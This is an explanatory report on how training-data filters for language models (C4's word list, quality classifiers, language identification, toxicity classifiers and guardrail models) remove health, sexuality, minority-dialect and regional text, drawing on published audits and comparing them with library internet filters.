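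The score measures how closely a page resembles the reference set, which is not quite the same as whether it is accurate or well written. For GPT-3, the developers' reference set was Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt several such filters in *AboutMe* and found that some worked like topic filters. A good page could score badly because the reference set rarely covered its topic.

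Some developers now use a language model to label text. Gold and colleagues had one rate 1.4 million pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 2. More than half the corpus scored below 1. Much of the text that scored below 2 was advertisements, social media logs and index pages, which the researchers described as less useful for learning a language but not necessarily harmful.

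Gowtham and colleagues used two quality classifiers. One selected pages resembling high-quality answers to questions, and the other selected pages resembling the questions in nine standard tests of language models. FLUX kept a page if either classifier selected it. This avoids the losses that build up when filters run in sequence, but the two classifiers together still kept only about 27% of the text that reached them.

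Many quality filters are fixed rules about form. A common set, first written for DeepMind's Gopher model, includes a rule that a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words. The upper limit would remove *Middlemarch* if the whole novel were on one page. In a test of FLUX, the upper limit removed fewer than 6,000 documents and the lower limit removed 9 million, but the long documents contained nearly four times as much text as the short ones.

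Language identification filters estimate the probability that a page is in a given language. For English, C4 required a probability of 0.99, while Meta's LLaMA required only 0.5. Lucy and colleagues found that pages made up mostly of product names tended to score low. They also found that filters could miss English pages from some parts of the world because the tools treat each page as having one language.

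For mixed-language pages, the scoring method can matter as much as the cut-off. In an example from Gowtham and colleagues, a page that is 40% English and 60% French scores 0.70 for English if the tool scores the whole page at once, but 0.38 if it scores each line and averages the results. FLUX's cut-off is 0.65, so the page would be kept under the first method and removed under the second.

### Which filters do open corpora use in 2026?

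Large open corpora generally start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and now filter it mostly with address filters, language identification, rules about form, and quality classifiers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists the steps for two of these corpora, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline. FineWeb uses an address filter, language identification and several sets of rules, including some from C4 and Gopher. DCLM-baseline also uses rules, then a quality classifier. Of the Common Crawl pages that pass as English, about 33% survive FineWeb's filters and 47% survive C4's.

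Dolma 3 combines all of these methods. Its quality classifier has a separate threshold for each topic, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). This should make the filter less likely to remove a whole subject just because pages about it tend to score low.

Filters for offensive text are less uniform. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers an English and Chinese model, added a classifier for sensitive content. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) moved pages with high toxicity scores from its Portuguese corpus into a separate collection instead of deleting them, so anyone can still check the classifier's decisions or study the material.

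C4's word list is still in use, but not always as Google used it. ELMOD's developers applied its German and English versions as a ratio. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used it to search for offensive text in training data. Gowtham and colleagues treated Google's original rule, which removes a page for a single match, as part of a standard set of filters. They dropped the rule from FLUX and ended up with 27.2 billion tokens instead of 23.4 billion. They also changed several other rules, so the list doesn't account for the whole difference.

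None of the steps described for DCLM-baseline or Dolma 3 removes a page because its text contains a single listed word. Findings about C4's list are therefore good evidence of what a crude word list does, but weaker evidence about the newest open corpora. However, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls keyword dictionaries a popular way to filter.

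### When harmful pages are rare

A filter with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of what it removes. Take an imaginary corpus of a billion documents, of which 2% are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Documents | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 million | 18 million | 2 million |
| Harmless | 980 million | 49 million | 931 million |

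The filter removes 67 million documents, but only 18 million of them are harmful, so its precision is 27%. It removes the other 49 million by mistake because harmless documents far outnumber harmful ones, and 5% of the harmless documents is more than 90% of the harmful ones.

The same filter would have a precision of 95% in a test where half the documents were harmful, because it would correctly flag 45 of every 100 documents and wrongly flag 2.5. Developers often test classifiers on sets with plenty of harmful examples, since they need enough of them to measure recall. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision on the web.

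A developer might reasonably accept these mistakes. The filter reduces the harmful share of the corpus from 2% to about 0.2%, and although it also removes 5% of the harmless text, there is plenty more. If that loss seems too high, the developer can raise the threshold. Anthropic tuned a threshold this way to balance safety against usefulness in experiments on removing dangerous knowledge.

The tradeoff is worse if the mistakes are concentrated in one subject. Suppose 1% of the imaginary corpus, or 10 million documents, is about health, and all of it is harmless. Suppose the filter flags a quarter of these documents, close to the rate at which library filters on Kaiser's intermediate setting blocked sites about condoms. The filter then removes 2.5 million health documents and leaves 7.5 million in a corpus of 933 million, so health's share falls from 1% to 0.8%.

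That is a large loss for one subject, but it barely changes the overall error rate. The filter wrongly removes 5% of all harmless pages, and 4.8% of those that aren't about health.

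## Do training-data filters remove health and sexuality material?

Filters based on word lists remove health and sexuality material. The list Google used for its C4 dataset removed pages about medicine, infant care and same-sex marriage along with the pornography. There is less evidence on newer datasets, and it is somewhat reassuring, but no one seems to have measured what share of sex-education pages a current filter removes.

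### What the C4 list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* provided the first systematic evidence. The researchers drew a random sample of 100,000 pages from the roughly 30 million that the word list had removed. They used a program to group the pages into 50 clusters based on their distinctive words, then looked at what each cluster was about.

Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the pages. Others were about science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

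The remaining 69% were not all mistakes. Google wanted to remove hateful and obscene language as well as sexual text, and some of the clusters consisted of hate speech. Clusters also group pages by subject rather than by how offensive they are, so a gaming forum full of insults would be grouped with other gaming pages, and a clinic's advice on contraception might be placed in a sexual cluster. The 31% is therefore only a rough guide to the list's precision. But a whole cluster about infant care is unlikely to be offensive. Those pages were probably removed because pages about breastfeeding use words that the list bans.

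The audit describes only the pages the list removed, so it doesn't show whether those included a large or tiny share of the web's medical writing. The Kaiser researchers instead started with health sites and counted how many the filters blocked.

The C4 researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity word, such as "gay", "Muslim", "woman" and "European", to see which ones went with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often a word and a removal occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

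PMI = log [ P(word and removal) / (P(word) × P(removal)) ]

If a list removes 8% of all pages but 24% of the pages containing a certain word, the fraction inside the brackets of the PMI formula is 3. For a word unrelated to removal, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. Words for sexual orientation had the highest PMI, above words for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual", which suggests that the list tends to remove any discussion of sexuality, not only writing about gay people.

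To see whether these removals were mistakes, the researchers read random samples of 50 removed pages. They found that 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive. Several dealt with same-sex marriage or dating, and the filter may have removed them because "same-sex" contains a banned word.

About 78% of the removed "lesbian" pages and 64% of the removed "gay" pages were offensive or sexual, and so were correctly removed by the list's own standard. A developer who mainly wanted to keep out pornography might accept that. But the rest was ordinary writing that should not have been removed by that standard, and at these rates it adds up to a lot of text. The samples are also small, so the true share of inoffensive pages could be anywhere from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

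The list affected at least one model's vocabulary. Google built the vocabulary of T5, the model it trained on C4, from the filtered text. Because "sex" had disappeared from that text, T5 has no single token for the word and splits it into "s" and "ex".

The researchers recommended that developers stop using such lists on web text.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit of several filters. They started with about 103,000 English pages from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and picked out sentences that mentioned people of a particular gender or from a particular part of the world. Then they ran four filters on them: the C4 word list, a list of slurs from the Hatebase database, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

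They also ran Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge. All three are guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers and block the ones they class as unsafe.

The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

| Sentences mentioning | C4 list | Slur list | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
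|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| People questioning their gender | 62.3% | 4.8% | 50.9% | 32.0% | 58.0% | 66.9% |
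| Gender non-conforming people | 61.8% | 5.5% | 30.9% | 1.8% | 21.8% | 43.6% |

Stranisci and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups. The three guardrails flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, and women more often than men. Among the filters, only the C4 list shows a large gap in both comparisons. The slur list and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people.

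The C4 list's gap has at least two possible causes, which the audit doesn't separate. Pornography has its own vocabulary for transgender people, and a list of sexual words should catch it. But a medical or legal page about transgender people may also contain a banned word, in a phrase like "sex assigned at birth".

The regional differences are even larger:

| Region mentioned | C4 list | Slur list | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
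|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Eastern Europe | 76.2% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 19.0% | 74.6% |
| Caribbean | 70.9% | 3.3% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.5% | 56.2% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 70.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 36.9% | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Northern America | 64.7% | 6.7% | 22.4% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 61.5% |
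| Northern Europe | 49.2% | 9.4% | 32.7% | 11.5% | 28.9% | 41.3% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Southern Asia | 43.4% | 1.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% | 23.1% | 32.1% |
| Western Asia | 34.6% | 15.8% | 29.8% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 38.7% |

Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations scheme the researchers used, compared with 26.2% for all other regions combined. No obvious property of Central America explains a rate that high. Many of the sentences may have come from near-identical pages, such as pornography sorted by nationality. The audit's margins of error are calculated as if each sentence were independent evidence, so many near-copies would make the result look stronger than it is.

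Flagging rates for the other regions don't follow a simple pattern of rich and poor. The C4 list flagged mentions of Australia and New Zealand twice as often as mentions of Western Asia. Some of these groups are very small. Only 9,975 sentences mentioned any region, and the percentages for Eastern Europe are consistent with just 63 sentences.

### Why these are not removal rates

According to the audit, the researchers calculated these rates only among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the C4 list would not remove 77% of everything written about transgender people.

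This makes comparisons between groups risky as well. Suppose, using invented totals, that the four filters together flag 1,000 of every 100,000 sentences about cisgender people and 600 of every 100,000 about transgender people. At the rates in the table, the C4 list would flag 485 of the first group and 461 of the second, so it would remove slightly fewer sentences about transgender people despite its much higher rate in the table. The same effect pushes the Central American figure close to 100%. The other filters flagged so few of those sentences that nearly all of them must have entered the sample because the C4 list flagged them. The sampling can't explain the guardrails' high rates, because the guardrails weren't used to choose the sentences.

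The figures don't quite fit the audit's description, either. If every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 77%. Perhaps the researchers used a different threshold for one of the classifiers when they chose the sentences.

An earlier test gives a better idea of the scale. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for named people in ordinary Common Crawl pages, whether or not a filter had flagged them, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. The Dolma classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Women therefore lost a share of their mentions roughly two to three times as large as men did, but most mentions of both survived. (The test removed single sentences. Google's rule removes the whole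 page, so it would take more.)

Some of that gap comes from the filters working as intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common for Western women in the full sample. The C4 list's most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Since every sentence in the test named someone, the list probably also mistakenly matched a few men named Dick.

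### Harmful text that the filters missed

Stranisci and colleagues also checked 257,210 sentences from the same pages that none of the four filters had flagged. MD-Judge classed 2,948 of them, or about 1%, as toxic or demeaning, the kind of text three of the filters are supposed to catch.

That number comes from a single guardrail, and the audit gives good reason to doubt guardrails. The two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, compared with 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Individual examples are more convincing. The students wanted to remove an advertisement for webcam sex, but all four filters passed it because it contained no banned word or insult.

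The students' verdicts also have limits. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but because both kept most of what they read, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. Hard cases were also overrepresented in the sample.

"Keep" doesn't always mean "harmless" either. The students most often wanted to keep a sentence because it gave practical information, as with the sentence about warts. They gave this reason for 76 sentences. But they would have kept another 22 because removing them would make sex workers less visible, and one of those advertised "call girls" in Hyderabad, which many developers would want a filter to remove.

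### Health and sex education in newer corpora

*Towards Safer Pretraining* comes closest to a measurement for a newer corpus. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The model marked pages as "toxic" if they promoted something harmful and "topical" if they only discussed it. Topical pages about sex include clinical advice, nudity in art and lessons about consent.

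| Type of page | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical: sex | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Topical: self-harm, eating disorders, addiction | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Topical: illegal activities | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Topical: hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Topical: misinformation and bias | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Toxic: sex | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

C4 and FineWeb contain a smaller share of shopping pages than Common Crawl does, so almost everything else makes up a larger share, including health pages in general. In C4, the share of topical pages roughly doubled for every subject except sex, where it didn't change. If the share of harmless pages about sex had also doubled, it would be about 1% of C4, so roughly half of these pages seem to be missing.

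In FineWeb, the share of harmless pages about sex nearly tripled, much like the shares of the other subjects. The paper's text describes sex as an exception in both corpora, but its figures show this only for C4. FineWeb relies on web addresses to keep out adult sites, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), so the difference would make sense if C4's word list caused the loss there.

This is indirect evidence. The three samples contain different pages from different years, the percentages are small and rounded, and *Towards Safer Pretraining* describes FineWeb as keyword-filtered too. A proper test would run each filter on the same set of sex-education pages and count how many it removed.

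A filter that considers a page's purpose could probably do better. When GPT-4o labelled 491 pages that human experts had also judged, its precision on toxic sexual pages was 89% and its recall was 87%. On hate and violence, the figures were 73% and 61%, partly because GPT-4o mistook news reports of hateful acts for hate. Sex may be one of the easier subjects for such a filter, although the test included only 41 toxic sexual pages.

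There is less evidence about harm-reduction advice, which helps people who use drugs do so more safely. The closest row covers self-harm, eating disorders and addiction, and its share rises in both corpora. But *Towards Safer Pretraining* counts "instructional content for substance abuse" as toxic, and a guide to safer injecting could easily fall under that heading. A developer who filtered with its labels might remove the guide on purpose. However, all four filters in the 2026 audit let through an advertisement for cannabis gummies.

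### School filters used on training data

Some corpora are filtered with the same kind of address list that schools use. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the OSCAR corpus, takes its list of adult sites from UT1 and notes that UT1 is usually used to control internet access in schools. UT1's adult category had about 3.7 million entries at the time.

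RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, used the same list. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that its developers decided against a word list for page text because the C4 audit had shown that such lists remove legal and medical pages. The filter did check web addresses for suspicious words, much as FLUX does, but it counted "sex" only alongside a second such word, like "webcam". The strictest word list left out "ass" because it occurs in "Massachusetts".

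The developers tried the address list on 832 million pages, and it matched 0.73% of them. They then checked by hand every listed site that accounted for more than 4,000 pages. They found fewer than 100 harmless sites, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, and took them off the list. These sites had made up a significant part of the blocked pages. The check would have missed wrongly listed sites with fewer pages, such as a small sex-education charity with 200.

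The UT1 list has a separate category for sex-education sites that filters can mistake for pornography, according to ecosyste.ms' *ut1 blacklists*, though it contains only 20 sites. A developer could use this category as a list of exceptions. But FLUX rejects every site in any UT1 category, so if its copy includes this one, it removes sites that UT1's compilers had identified as harmless.

Olmo 3's developers also used a list of web addresses to remove adult sites. They then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, including "Adult Content". To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained small models on different mixtures and tested them. If the sorting software files a sex-education page under "Adult Content", the page's chance of being used therefore depends on how useful that whole topic proved to be. General medical text should be more likely to be used, because *Olmo 3* lists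 medical knowledge among the subjects its developers prioritized in those tests.

A corpus can also lack medical text for reasons unrelated to harm. RefinedWeb leaves out the website of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, which hosts millions of medical papers, because its developers expected people to add such sources from other collections.

### How closely does this match the library record?

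Library internet filters and the C4 filter affected similar subjects. "Gay" was among the worst-affected search terms in the Kaiser study, and words for sexual orientation had the strongest link to removal from C4. Both kinds of filter affected health pages in general much less.

Library filters and training-data filters also make some of the same individual mistakes. A library filter blocked the Dykes medical library because of its name, and "dykes" is one of the slur list's five most frequent matches in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test. The C4 list would also have blocked Dick Armey's official site, as library filters did.

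It is harder to say whether the errors are equally common. By a rough estimate, C4 lost half of its harmless pages about sex, and library filters at their most restrictive setting blocked 50% of sexual health sites. The C4 figure is so uncertain that the close match is probably luck, but it suggests that Google's list behaved more like a strict library setting than a loose one. FineWeb looks more like a library filter set to block only pornography.

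The choice of filter seems to matter more for training data than it did in libraries. At their least restrictive setting, the library filters all blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites. Among the harmful-text filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, the C4 list removed about 30 times as many mentions of Western women as Google's Perspective API, the most lenient classifier.

Neither audit tested for one-sided blocking like Camdenton's, where the filter blocked sites that supported gay rights but not sites that opposed them. The C4 audit counted words like "gay" and "homosexual", which both sides use, so it can't show whether the list removed one side's pages more often. Researchers could check this by sorting the removed pages by viewpoint, since both versions of C4 are public.

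## Do they remove minority dialects and the writing of less powerful groups?

Some filters do, though the evidence is much stronger for some groups than others. Google's word list for C4 removed pages classed as African American English nearly seven times as often as pages classed as White-aligned English, and toxicity classifiers make a similar mistake with tweets. Quality filters slightly favor writing from wealthier, more urban places.

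### Dialect in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examines whose writing the word list removed. The researchers couldn't determine the race of each page's author and thought guessing would be ethically questionable, so they estimated each page's dialect instead.

| Dialect | Removed by the word list | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
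| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

By these figures, C4 contains about 260,000 pages of African American English and would have contained about 440,000 without the word list. Those 440,000 pages would still have made up only about 0.1% of the corpus, so the dialect was already very scarce in the text before the list was applied.

The dialect labels come from a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. They trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, and matched each location to census figures on the race and ethnicity of the people living there. The model learned which words were typical of which areas. Given a new text, it estimates the probability of each of the four dialects in the table.

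There is some evidence that the labels are valid for tweets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the collection as public tweets that US users sent from mobile phones in 2013, and reports that the collection's creators checked that the two main groups of tweets differed in sound and grammar as linguists would expect. But web pages are very different from tweets. The tweets average only 19 tokens, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), while the pages removed by C4's word list averaged about 1,400. Researchers who study the tweets also usually count only labels with a probability above 80%. The C4 researchers used whichever dialect was most probable, so a page could count as African American English with a probability of 30%.

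The labels also aren't independent of the word list. The model estimates dialect from vocabulary, and some of the words that mark a tweet as African American English, such as "ass" and a reclaimed form of the n-word, are on the C4 list. A single word can therefore make a page more likely to get that label and also get the page removed. Part of this is real bias, since a list that bans a dialect's everyday words will remove a lot of the dialect. But it could also inflate the 42%, because a pornographic page with slang that includes these words would count as African American English regardless of who wrote it. Deleting the banned words before estimating each page's dialect would show how much this matters.

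Nobody seems to have checked how much of the removed dialect text was harmless. The C4 researchers read samples of pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", but didn't do the same for dialect. If pages in African American English deserved removal no more often than pages in White-aligned English, at least 85% of their removals were mistakes. That assumption may well be wrong, because the dialect was identified by a model trained on tweets, and the pages it picked out could include an unusually large share of song lyrics and adult sites. The 42% removal rate is good evidence that the list affected the dialects differently, but it doesn't measure how often the list removed harmless pages.

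### Why toxicity classifiers flag in-group speech

Researchers know more about errors in toxicity classifiers, because they have compared the classifiers' outputs with human labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) begins with a few phrases that speakers of African American English understand as harmless. Google's Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. It gave "What's up, bro!" a score of 7% and a friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur a score of 90%.

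The researchers then trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and one with about 100,000. The classifier trained on the smaller set wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The classifier trained on the larger set wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

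The classifier trained on the larger set, which overblocked tweets in African American English, also underblocked White-aligned tweets. It passed 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that people had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this. The classifier trained on the smaller set was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the White-aligned ones, so its accuracy was higher on the dialect it treats worse. Those figures are possible only if people had labelled nearly nine in ten of the test tweets in African American English as offensive. A classifier can be very accurate on such a set by calling almost everything offensive. The set's creators found their tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase, the slur database behind one of the word lists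 in the 2026 audit, which may explain why so many of the tweets were labelled offensive.

These results also depend on Blodgett's dialect model, so Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their own race. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave tweets by African American users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White users. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects, perhaps because many African Americans tweet in the dialect only sometimes or never. But it shows that the dialect labels alone don't explain the bias.

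Some of the bias comes from the people who label the examples. Sap and colleagues asked online workers to judge 1,351 tweets, and told some of them the likely dialect. Workers who weren't told said that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when workers were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same in every condition, so the workers' judgments depended partly on who they thought was speaking.

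If the original labels were too harsh on the dialect, the false-positive rates above are probably too low, because the test tweets had the same kind of labels.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same bias in all of them. Labellers' beliefs also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2022 study in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

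### Have newer classifiers fixed the problem?

Adversarial training is a partial remedy. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a second program to predict a text's dialect from the hate speech classifier's internal calculations. They penalized the classifier when the second program succeeded, so the classifier learned to rely less on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English and barely affected how well the classifier detected hate speech.

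It is unclear how many developers use anything like this on training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to stop filters from removing text about minorities. They named Dolma as a notable exception because its developers had tested their toxicity classifier on several varieties of English. These were national varieties, from places such as India, Jamaica, Singapore and East Africa. The test is useful for a corpus with readers all over the world, but it can't show how the classifier treats a dialect spoken within one country, such as African American English.

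The threshold also affects how much any bias matters. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the developers chose a threshold of 0.4, which removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, mainly to keep the corpus large enough. A threshold of 0.0004 would have removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The developers planned stricter thresholds for later versions, which could remove a lot more harmless dialect.

Classifiers built on language models have trouble with in-group speech too. Stranisci and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models did worst at judging texts written by the communities the tools were supposed to protect, including queer authors who used reclaimed slurs. In their own audit, automated systems flagged a sentence praising two characters, "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen", but the human reviewers wanted to keep it.

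Tests of newer classifiers often reuse the old data. *How AI Fails* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 texts in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English, all from Blodgett's collection of tweets. Slang changes quickly, so a classifier could do well on tweets from 2013 and still misjudge how people write now. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of attempts to fix such biases, also warns that identifying a dialect from writing alone is "tricky and contended".

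### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Quality filters can exclude some people's writing more than others'. A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular news may keep more writing by the kinds of people who write those things. Quality filters have no real counterpart among library products, because libraries didn't install filters to block bad writing.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this on US high school newspapers. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. The writers were all students at similar publications, which makes the effect of where they lived easier to see. The sample wasn't random, since it included only schools that used one company's website template.

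Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and more educated areas got higher average scores, but each factor had a small effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score was about one point higher where home values were twice as high, where the share of adults with a college degree was 17 percentage points higher, or where the share of people living in urban areas was 14 percentage points higher. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

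The study doesn't show a separate bias against Black or Hispanic students. When the researchers added the racial makeup of each school to their calculations, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect, and home values no longer did either. In another version, they added the local Republican vote, and the effect of living in a rural area was no longer significant. Wealth, education, race, politics and location are so closely related in the US that it's hard to say which of them the filter responds to.

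An article's subject affected its score much more than the school's location did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher than food pieces. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. By these estimates, a student in a poor rural district who writes about the election will usually outscore a student in a rich suburb who writes about restaurants.

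A developer could defend this if the filter measured something valuable, but Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that it did:

- News from factually reliable outlets scored no better than news from unreliable ones. One article scored 93 out of 100 although it falsely reported that Germany was starving unvaccinated people.
- Essays from an English proficiency exam scored only slightly higher if human examiners had given them high marks. The essay question had a far larger effect. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 74, while essays about the best way to travel averaged 5.
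- Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score below amateur fan fiction.

GPT-3's developers used the scores to set each page's chance of being included, so a low-scoring page could still be included. A difference of a few points between schools would therefore have changed the mix of text only a little. Other developers have used similar scores with a fixed cutoff, which can exclude more of a low-scoring group.

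### Ten filters on ten million websites

Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, which they used to find out what the sites' creators did and where they were based. They then ran six quality filters and four language identification tools on another random page from each site. For most of the filters, they checked whose pages would be lost if a developer removed the lowest-scoring 10%. A filter that ignored who had written a page and what it was about would remove about 10% of every group's pages.

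Some groups lost much more. A copy of GPT-3's filter would remove 33% of pages by home inspectors and 23% of pages by real estate agents. A filter like the one used for LLaMA, which favors pages that Wikipedia cites, would remove about a quarter of pages by quilters and crafters. The copy of GPT-3's filter ranked 38% of pages by news correspondents and 37% of pages by game developers in the top-scoring 10%. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on all five quality filters that give scores, though the relationship was weak.

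These aren't necessarily mistakes. A home inspector's website may be mostly advertising, which many developers would be glad to remove. The case for removing quilting websites is weaker, because a model that learns about a craft mainly from encyclopedias and news stories may miss what people who practice the craft know.

Gopher's rules, which set fixed limits on a page's form, removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. Many fashion pages are little more than product names and pictures.

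The clearest regional losses came from language identification. The tool CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed another test for English. This was partly because 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to businesses selling equipment, whose pages scored badly everywhere. But Asian sites still scored lowest after the researchers adjusted for topic and page length.

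The tools treat each page as having one language, so they can reject a whole page of good English from Hong Kong because the writer added a Chinese translation for local readers. Scoring each paragraph separately would let a developer keep the English parts. The tools also sometimes mistook an English paragraph for another language because it contained foreign names.

The study probably understates this problem, because the researchers had to leave out any page that failed the first test for English. Filters also can't explain every regional gap. In C4, India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, but those figures are based on where a site's servers are, and many sites rent servers abroad.

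The researchers had predicted that organizations would do better than individuals because organizations can pay editors, but nearly all the filters favored individuals' pages. The researchers also found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its scores. So the filters favor some groups over others, but not simply those with more money or power. The study didn't look at race or gender, since few people state them on an "about" page.

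### When filters remove more men than women

Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, mentioned in the previous section, covers the people named in texts rather than the people who wrote them. Each of their samples had about 128,000 mentions, and they looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata. "Post-colonial" in their results means people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each of seven filters would remove.

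| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter: Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
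| Quality filter: pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and most of the toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. Both quality filters did the reverse, and they removed far more text overall. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The C4 list would lower that to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. Using both would probably leave women with a larger share of the mentions than before filtering.

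A quality filter still isn't a good way to protect women from bias. It might remove the mentions of women that a model most needs, and it leaves most of the harmful text in place. The Reddit-based filter removed about 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier also don't establish why men lost more. The database covers only people notable enough to be in Wikidata, most of them Western men, so the result may not hold for ordinary people.

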